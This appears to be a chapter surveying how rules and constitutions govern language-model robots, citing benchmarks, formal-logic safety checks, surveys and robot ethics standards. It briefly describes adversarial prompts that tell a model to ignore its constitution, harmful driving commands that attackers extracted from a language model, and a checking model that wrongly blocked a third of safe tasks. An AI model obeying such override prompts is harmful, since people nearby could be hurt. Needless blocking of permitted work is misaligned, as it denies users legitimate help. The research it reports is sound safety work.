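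The adversarial mode is a mild attack, since the prompt still tells the model to obey its constitution. A real attacker would tell it to ignore the constitution. The test was also harder for the base model than for the others. Without a constitution, the base model could only judge whether an action was desirable, and the prompt reversed that judgment.

The same rules can affect two models differently. On the injury questions, Asimov's laws lowered Gemini's agreement with people from 89.7% to 87.6% but raised that of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo from 90.6% to 92.0%. A list of six generated rules raised agreement for both models, to 94.7% for Gemini and 93.2% for GPT-4 Turbo. A company that replaces its robot's language model should therefore test the rules again, even if they are unchanged.

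Sermanet and colleagues also connected the model to live video and asked it about objects on a table. It correctly allowed someone to cut a banana with a knife and forbade using the knife on a hand. Another time, it forbade cutting the banana because a rule required care with fragile items. That answer missed what Arnold and Scheutz call the spirit of the rule. The model also objected to cutting an egg, which it classed as a living thing. One generated rule barred the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision, which would be absurd in most homes but might suit some hospitals. The researchers recommend that people edit each constitution for the place where the robot will work.

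### Rules from science fiction

Stories about robots contain many moral conflicts that real robots have not yet faced. For *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) asked a language model to recall decisions by machines in 824 films, television series, novels and science books, and to invent alternatives. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, for example, the computer HAL 9000 refuses to let an astronaut back into the spacecraft. The alternatives include opening the airlock and explaining the mission's secret purpose.

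The model produced 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers, but the evaluation used only 51 questions from six works. Three people labelled the answers, and the main results cover the 189 answers on which all three agreed. The fictional machines' decisions matched the human labels 21.2% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched them 79.4% of the time without a constitution and up to 95.8% with one.

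According to the paper's abstract, this increase came from generated constitutions, but in the results table the 95.8% is the score for Asimov's three laws with one amendment. Asimov's original laws scored 91.0%. In the adversarial mode, the amended laws fell to 45.0% and the original laws to 70.9%, while a generated list of 128 rules reached 92.3%. The advantage of the generated rules was therefore in resisting a hostile prompt rather than in answering ordinary questions.

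Sermanet and colleagues suggest that a generally capable AI would probably have too much common sense to misread its orders as badly as the machines in these stories do. The evidence for this is weak. Language models were trained on a great deal of text about HAL and the Terminator, and removing the characters' names does not make their stories unfamiliar. Recognising the wrong answer on a list is also much easier than avoiding the wrong action during a task.

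### Recognising which norm applies

A constitution helps only if the model can tell which of its rules matter. The model sometimes needs a norm to understand a request. When someone in a shared kitchen asks for a mug, the robot should bring a clean one if they want a drink and a dirty one if they are washing up. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models on 9,000 written scenes of this kind. The scenes cover seven norms and two conflicts between norms, such as whether to clear up a hazard before a dirty object.

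Each model received a description of the scene, then the same description with a formal version in logic, and finally both with a list of the norms. These are the results for four of the models, as the percentage of correct objects:

| Model | Description only | With formal version | With formal version and norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0% | 59.6% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.6% | 51.4% | 93.6% |
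| Qwen-2.5 14B | 44.8% | 45.1% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3 3B | 33.7% | 12.0% | 26.6% |

For GPT-4.1, the list of norms accounted for nearly all of the improvement. This is good evidence for writing norms down even when they seem obvious. The smallest Llama model did not benefit, so a small model that runs on the robot may not be able to use a constitution. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may need less help.

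The "correct" answers are also less certain than the percentages suggest. Abrams and colleagues generated the 9,000 scenes from 51 that they had tested on people. Depending on the norm, people picked only the expected object in 31% to 65% of responses, though in many others they picked it along with something else. A robot in a real kitchen could ask the person which mug they meant.

Robots also have to recognise norms in what they see. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) gave five models 30 short stories and 30 comic strips of the same stories. The stories were about knocking before entering, littering, queuing, punctuality and giving up a seat. The models had to identify the norm, say whether anyone had broken it, and describe how bystanders reacted.

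On average, the models answered 95.3% of questions correctly from the text and 83.6% from the pictures. GPT-4o did best, with 98.75% on text and 92.5% on pictures, and Llama 4 Maverick did worst, with 92.0% and 76.7%. In the hardest stories, which involved a norm about other norms, someone scolds bystanders for not objecting to a violation. A social situation is easier to read in a comic strip than through a robot's camera, because the artist chooses four moments that tell the story.

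Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *NORA*, used first-person video instead. Their models watched about five seconds of everyday activity and had to suggest reasonable next actions, with visible facts and reasons to support them. The researchers compared the answers with reference annotations that people had prepared for 190 clips. They scored the actions (A), the facts (F) and the links between them (S) from 0 to 1, then combined the scores:

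R = (A × F × S)^(1/3)

Because the scores are multiplied, a model cannot make up for ignoring the facts by suggesting a plausible action. Of the twelve models tested, GPT-5.2 had the highest R (0.385), followed by GPT-5.1 (0.381) and Gemini 3 Flash (0.359). The models were generally better at describing relevant facts than at finding the full range of reasonable actions. In one clip, the person wearing the camera holds out a shuttlecock to a nearby badminton player. Qwen3-VL 8B recognised the game but suggested serving the shuttlecock over the net.

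A sensible action can score badly because the annotators did not think of it, so GPT-5.2's score of 0.385 does not mean that it was right 38.5% of the time. When three people each suggested one action for each of 30 clips, their average score against the reference actions was only 0.257. GPT-5.2 scored 0.370 on the same measure over the full set, though Li and colleagues warn that this was not a controlled comparison.

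### When the model moves the arm

All these tests evaluate answers given in words. Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, so there may be no written plan to check against a constitution.

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models distinguish safe from unsafe versions of the same movement. It pairs each unsafe task, such as handing a baby a knife, with a safe one that needs the same motor skill, such as handing the baby a toy. Without the safe task for comparison, a robot too clumsy to deliver the knife might appear to have refused.

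The researchers trained a model called π0 on demonstrations of safe tasks only and ran it on a real robot arm, with a soft mannequin standing in for the baby. They then trained another version that also learned from examples of refusal, in which the robot approaches the objects and returns to its resting position. The table shows how often each version completed the tasks:

| Task | Safe version, safe training only | Unsafe version, safe training only | Safe version, with refusals | Unsafe version, with refusals |
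|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand something to a baby | 89% | 82% | 83% | 0% |
| Insert something into an outlet | 33% | 25% | 33% | 1% |
| Discard a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 55% | 0% |
| Mix cleaning products | 29% | 17% | 31% | 1% |
| Discard valuables | 42% | 41% | 35% | 0% |
| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% | 47.4% | 0.4% |

With only safe training, the robot was nearly as likely to complete a dangerous task as a harmless one. Some of its failures were not refusals, since in simulation π0 reached the point just before completion in 80% of its attempts at the unsafe outlet task, compared with 78% for the matching safe task. Three other models also completed more unsafe tasks as they became better at safe ones.

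A language model's refusals in conversation are therefore poor evidence that a robot built on it will refuse to act. Chen and colleagues suspect that training on movements teaches a model to reproduce them without teaching it when they are permissible.

Training on refusals almost eliminated unsafe completions on the real arm. In simulation, the remaining failures were concentrated in tasks whose safe and unsafe versions looked or sounded alike. The refusal examples came from the same kinds of scenario as the tests, so the robot may not refuse a task that involves an unfamiliar hazard. A norm learned this way also has no wording that a hospital could inspect or amend.

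### Enforcing rules outside the model

A designer can also leave the robot's main model unchanged and put a separate check between it and the motors, as Arkin did with his ethical governor. Chen and colleagues used another AI model, Qwen3-VL 32B, to check the scene and the instruction and stop the robot if the task seemed unsafe. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard, but none of the hazards to property, such as throwing away a wallet or a ring. It also stopped a third of the safe tasks in the fire category.

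Sermanet and colleagues tried a similar check on harmful commands that attackers had obtained from a language model controlling a self-driving vehicle, such as driving into a pedestrian. Without a constitution, the second model rejected five of seven commands. It rejected all seven when the prompt told it to reason step by step and warned it that the situation was real. With some constitutions, it rejected all seven without either addition. But a model that rejected every command it saw would also have scored seven out of seven. The researchers add that no constitution can help if the second model has no trustworthy information. For example, a robot told to deliver a cake cannot know from the text alone that the package contains a bomb.

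A second approach translates the rules into temporal logic and gives them to an ordinary program to enforce. Suppose a home robot must never carry a hot drink into a room with a child in it. In LTL, the logic that Kasenberg and Scheutz used for their vacuum robot's norms, the rule is:

G ¬(carryingHotDrink ∧ childInRoom)

Before each step of the language model's plan, the program checks whether the step would make both statements true. If so, it blocks the step, and the model has to find another plan. The "safety chip" works this way, translating a user's constraints into LTL and removing the actions that would violate them. RoboGuard instead uses a protected language model to work out what general safety rules require in the robot's current surroundings, and a program then makes the plan comply with those requirements.

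Designers can measure how often a model obeyed a constitution in its prompt during past tests, but the next unsuitable instruction may still get through, as 14 of AutoRT's 31 unsuitable tasks did. A program that checks each step against a formula blocks every forbidden one, whatever the prompt contains, as long as the formula correctly expresses the intended rule, the robot's information is accurate and the program predicts each step correctly.

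Those conditions are hard to meet because robots often rely on language models to meet them, and the models can make mistakes. If a model mistranslates the rule about hot drinks, the program will enforce the wrong rule. Even if the translation is correct, when a vision model fails to detect the child behind the sofa, the formula is satisfied and the robot carries the tea into the room. A person can check a short list of formulas before the robot starts work. Formulas that a model writes afresh for each room are harder to check, but they can cover situations that nobody listed in advance.

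Formal rules work best for things a robot can measure. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that handles continuous measurements, for rules about things such as contact force, tilt and slipping objects. One rule limits the tilt of a carried object to 15 degrees, and another limits contact force to 200 newtons. The formula also gives how far a measurement is from the limit, so a contact at 201 newtons counts as a much smaller violation than one at 500.

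Fan and colleagues applied the rules to recordings of simulated robots after each run. Fifteen robot models completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks but broke at least one rule in 18% to 28% of runs. On a set of kitchen tasks, robots broke a rule in 38% to 56% of successful runs, depending on the model. To prevent such violations instead of recording them, a program would have to predict them, because a sensor registers 500 newtons only after the robot has hit something.

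Even these physical rules depend on context. A robot has to tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack, so Fan and colleagues label each task and switch off the rules that the task requires breaking. The rule against tilting is then off for the whole task, including the walk to the rack, when tilting an open bottle would still spill the wine. Confidentiality rules are even harder to apply. A formula can forbid a robot to repeat confidential information, but no sensor detects whether a patient's remark was confidential, so the program would need a language model to judge that before it could enforce the rule.

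## Who decides which rules a robot follows

Designers have taken robots' rules from many sources. Arkin used the laws of war, Shim and Arkin used clinical guidance, and the Andersons asked ethicists. Other systems learned norms from individual users or used a constitution that a language model generated from data. These sources differ in how much authority they have over the people who live with the robot, and in how easy it is to check whether the robot has complied.

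| Source | Reason to accept its rules | Reason for doubt | How easily a machine can check them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional codes | Doctors and nurses already answer to them | Professions write them for trained people who can use discretion | Poorly, because they use words like "dignity" |
| Ethicists | They give arguments that others can examine | Nobody chose them to decide for patients | Well, once a person has scored each case |
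| Public surveys | They can include the people the robot will affect | A majority may overlook a minority's rights | Well, if the questions are about specific actions |
| Technical standards | Engineers know what robots can do | Manufacturers often help to write them | Very well for forces and speeds, poorly for deception |
| Law | Governments can enforce it, and courts can settle disputes | It may be vague, slow or unjust | Anywhere from very well to hardly at all |

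The rules with the most authority are often the hardest to check. For a care robot, a nurse's duty of confidentiality has more authority than a limit on contact force, but the force limit is far easier to test.

### Experts and the public

A Georgia Tech project that included Arkin set out to compare ordinary people's moral views with specialists'. In *From HHI to HRI* (HHI stands for human-human interaction), Borenstein, Melo Cruz and colleagues describe surveys of American adults and of ethics experts about when one person may deceive another. In one scenario, someone plays a board game with a child, and in the other, someone teaches an older adult to sort pills into a container.

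The researchers varied the scenarios to find out which details mattered. The learner or opponent was either calm or frustrated. In the game, the player could either lose on purpose or let the child get away with cheating, which the researchers consider arguably worse. A later survey of a new group of adults added a scenario about teaching a young child to swim and a version of the game with an adult opponent. If people accept a white lie only when the other person is frustrated, for example, a robot that follows their view must be able to recognise frustration.

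The overview by Borenstein and colleagues describes this design but gives no results, so it doesn't show how much the two groups disagree. They also say it is largely an open question whether judgments about people carry over to robots. The mine experiments give some reason to doubt that they do, since participants sometimes judged a robot and a repairman differently for the same decision.

If the groups did disagree, a designer could not easily choose between them. Ethicists are probably better at noticing when their own answers conflict, but the public has a better claim to decide what it will accept at home. Still, healthy adults cannot waive a patient's right to confidentiality, no matter how many of them answer the survey.

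### Choosing a care robot's rules by survey

Another group of researchers acted as if they were developing a care robot and used a survey to find rules for it that almost everyone would accept. Of the 304 people who completed the online questionnaire, they kept 223 in the United States who had passed attention checks.

Participants read about Annie, who refuses her prescribed medicine and will develop a medical condition as a result. The story had eight versions, with conditions ranging from mild vision impairment to acute schizophrenia. For each version, participants chose which of 12 actions the robot would be permitted to take. Six affected Annie's privacy, from doing nothing to texting people on a list she could not change. The other six affected her autonomy, from accepting her decision to holding her down and giving her the medicine by force.

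More than 75% of participants agreed with each other on about half of the combinations of action and condition. The researchers derived five rules from the answers:

| What participants thought | The rule |
|---|---|
| Repeating the request is very acceptable | Always repeat the request |
| Restraining Annie is unacceptable, whatever the condition | Never restrain a patient |
| Taking no action is unacceptable if she will develop acute schizophrenia | Always take some action in this case |
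| For the three most severe conditions, it is acceptable to record her refusal privately or tell her doctor or a trusted person | Record the refusal, and tell the doctor, a trusted person or both |
| For the four mildest conditions, it is unacceptable to remove her entertainment, confine her or restrain her | Never limit the patient's autonomy in these cases |

Two of these rules don't follow from the participants' answers. Participants said that the robot *may* repeat the request and *may* tell the doctor, but the researchers concluded that it *should*. In deontic logic, permission to do something does not imply an obligation to do it. The other three rules are better supported because they come from judgments that something was unacceptable.

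Participants accepted more intervention as the condition became more severe, particularly when the intervention affected only privacy. Based on a regression, about 45% of participants would accept an average privacy action for the mildest condition and 67% for the most severe. For actions affecting autonomy, the share rose only from 32% to 43%.

The questionnaire gave no reason for Annie's refusal, although the Andersons' ethicists had considered it crucial whether a refusal was autonomous. If some participants imagined a confused Annie and others a well-informed one, they may have disagreed about the facts rather than the norm. The researchers suspect that such assumptions explain some of the disagreement and expect people to agree more about a real robot in a known setting.

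They also argue that a survey gives rules legitimacy because it consults the people affected, including patients, families and health workers. But their participants had a median age of 34, and few worked in health care. That sample is fine for a quick and cheap test of the method, though a manufacturer that wanted to cite the results to a care home would need to survey the residents.

### What technical standards require

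In BS 8611, a standard revised in 2023, the British Standards Institution advises robot designers to assess ethical risks the way they already assess physical ones. The hazards it lists include deception, loss of privacy and addiction to the robot. The standard is guidance, so designers decide how to reduce each risk and how much of it to accept.

IEEE 7007, published in 2021, is an ontology, a set of formally defined concepts and the relations between them. It covers norms and ethical principles, privacy, transparency, accountability and the handling of ethical violations. Engineers who use it can share a definition of "norm", and their programs can exchange information about norms, but it does not specify which norms to adopt.

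ISO 13482 comes closest of the three to rules that a machine can check. Its 2014 edition sets safety requirements for personal care robots, such as those that fetch things, support a person's movements or carry a passenger. Manufacturers have to identify and reduce hazards, for instance by limiting speed and force and providing a way to stop the robot. The standard also covers hazards from wrong autonomous decisions. A laboratory can measure how hard a robot presses on a dummy, but it would struggle to measure whether the robot had deceived someone, which is the kind of harm BS 8611 addresses.

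### China's guidelines and planned standard

In late 2026, two Chinese ministries addressed some of these less measurable harms. On 30 November, the Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical guidelines for the research and development of intelligent robots. Global Times reports that a subcommittee of China's national science ethics committee developed the guidelines around five principles: human well-being, safety under human oversight, privacy, fairness and accountability. According to IT之家's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则*, the amount of human supervision should depend on how autonomous the robot is, and developers must reassess the risks after a major update.

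Many of these duties fall on developers. For example, those who build companion robots must not optimise them for longer use or stronger emotional attachment. An auditor could search the training code for such a goal. But a robot trained only to please its user might still learn to encourage attachment, and the auditor's search would not detect this.

On 2 December, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced a plan for a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, lists the planned requirements. A robot would have to keep indicating that it is a robot, obtain the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact, and have a one-touch control that turns off its emotional mode. It would not be allowed to lead users into emotional dependence. The standard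 would also set requirements for data, including automatic protection in private settings and deletion within a time limit.

This ethics standard has not been written yet, although many news reports called it a draft. As N1's *Kina uvodi obavezne etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* explains, officials were asking for opinions on whether to begin the project, and drafters would then have 18 months to write the standard. It is one of nine planned together as part of a wider programme. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a proposal to complete at least 100 by 2028.

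A mandatory standard would have the force of law, unlike the voluntary code that Shanghai opened for signature in 2024. Xinmin Weekly (2025) describes that code's aim as making humanoid robots conform to human morality and ethical values, a requirement that no inspector could test. The ministry's process for making the new rules is easier to criticise. The public had seven days to comment, from 3 to 9 December, according to unwire.hk's *中國擬訂人形機械人倫理標準 限制過度情感陪伴* (2026). The main drafters that N1 lists include a standards institute, Peking University and three robot manufacturers: UBTECH, Unitree and AgiBot.

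It makes sense to involve manufacturers because they know which requirements a robot can meet, but the rules could also reduce their sales. Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* reports that in June UBTECH unveiled lifelike companions with silicone skin and more than 20 emotional expressions, with premium versions at about $137,000. A company that sells such robots is helping to define "excessive" companionship, so it has a financial interest in the definition.

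### Three duties in practice

A robot's duties to identify itself, ask before intimate contact and stop on command seem equally simple as written. The duty to stop comes from the science ministry's guidelines, which require developers to let people pause, adjust or terminate a robot's operation when necessary.

| Duty | What the robot has to detect | What it has to do | What is easy to check | What needs judgement |
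|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify itself as a robot | That it is switched on, and perhaps who is nearby | Display a marker or give reminders | Whether the marker or reminder is there | Whether people understand it |
| Ask before intimate contact | That the contact would be intimate, and that this person has agreed | Ask, wait, and go ahead only after a yes | Whether it asked | What counts as intimate, and how long a yes lasts |
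| Stop on command | A button press or a spoken order | Reach a safe state and hand over control | How quickly it responds to the button | Which state is safe, and who may give the order |

A robot's duty to identify itself is the easiest to check. An inspector can look for the marker on one robot and reasonably assume that others of the same model have it too. This matters because there would be far too many robots to watch in use. China expected to produce more than 100,000 humanoid robots in 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard barring humanoid robots from fostering emotional*.

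News reports differ on what the proposal requires. According to Global Times, a robot must identify itself for as long as it is switched on, while Eastern Eye describes an announcement each time it is switched on, followed by periodic reminders. A permanent light on the chest would satisfy the first reading, but a blind user could not see it. Spoken reminders would solve that problem but would wake a user who was asleep. The science ministry's guidelines also forbid a robot to imitate a human identity in ways that could cause mistaken identification, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). Whether a robot breaks this rule depends partly on the user, since someone with dementia may mistake it for a person despite the light.

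Asking before intimate contact is much harder. A designer might try to write the rule in linear temporal logic:

¬intimateContact U userConfirmed

This rules out intimate contact until the user confirms. But once she has confirmed, the formula places no further limit on the robot, so a yes in January would still cover contact in June. A better version is:

G (intimateContact → consentInForce)

A program can enforce a rule against intimate contact without consent at every step, provided that somebody defines when consent lapses and the robot can recognise intimate contact. A hand on a woman's lower back may be steadying her as she gets out of the bath or caressing her, and the force sensors would register much the same thing, so the robot would have to judge from the setting and the task. A cautious manufacturer could treat all contact as intimate, but a care robot would then have to ask before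 catching someone who was falling.

A manufacturer could also remove the function. When China barred minors from virtual romances on companion apps in July 2026, companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent removed intimate role-play from some of their chatbots, according to Eastern Eye. That is reasonable for a chatbot, but a care robot that never touched anyone intimately could not wash or dress a patient.

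A test engineer can check the duty to stop by pressing the stop button and timing the response. It is harder to decide what the robot should do next. If it is lifting a patient out of bed, cutting the power could drop him, and freezing would leave him in mid-air. It probably ought to lower him first, which means continuing to move after someone has ordered it to stop. The designer must also decide whose orders count. Briggs and Scheutz's robot checked whether the speaker had authority, but a visitor who sees a patient in distress should surely be able to stop the machine. It seems safer to let anyone stop it and to restrict who can start it again.

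### A conflict over records

Suppose a woman complains that her care robot touched her without asking, and the manufacturer replies that she had agreed. The planned standard covers tracing responsibility, so someone should be able to find out what happened. A recording would be the best evidence, but the contact took place in her bedroom, where the robot must switch on privacy protection automatically, and any data it did collect must be deleted on schedule. The list by 周 and 张 includes all of these duties but does not rank them.

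A designer who puts privacy first will keep no record, so neither side can prove its case, while one who puts accountability first will leave a microphone running in a bedroom. A compromise is to store a short log with the time, the robot's question and the answer it recognised. This protects most of the woman's privacy, and it would be enough to prove her case if the robot had never asked. But it would not help her if she had said no and the robot recognised it as yes, because the log would contain the same mistake.

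Keeping a few seconds of encrypted sound, which only she could release, would deal with that case. But it would also record her at one of the moments when she most wants privacy, and she would have to complain before the sound was deleted. The drafters could decide how long to keep it, and if they don't, an engineer at the manufacturer will.
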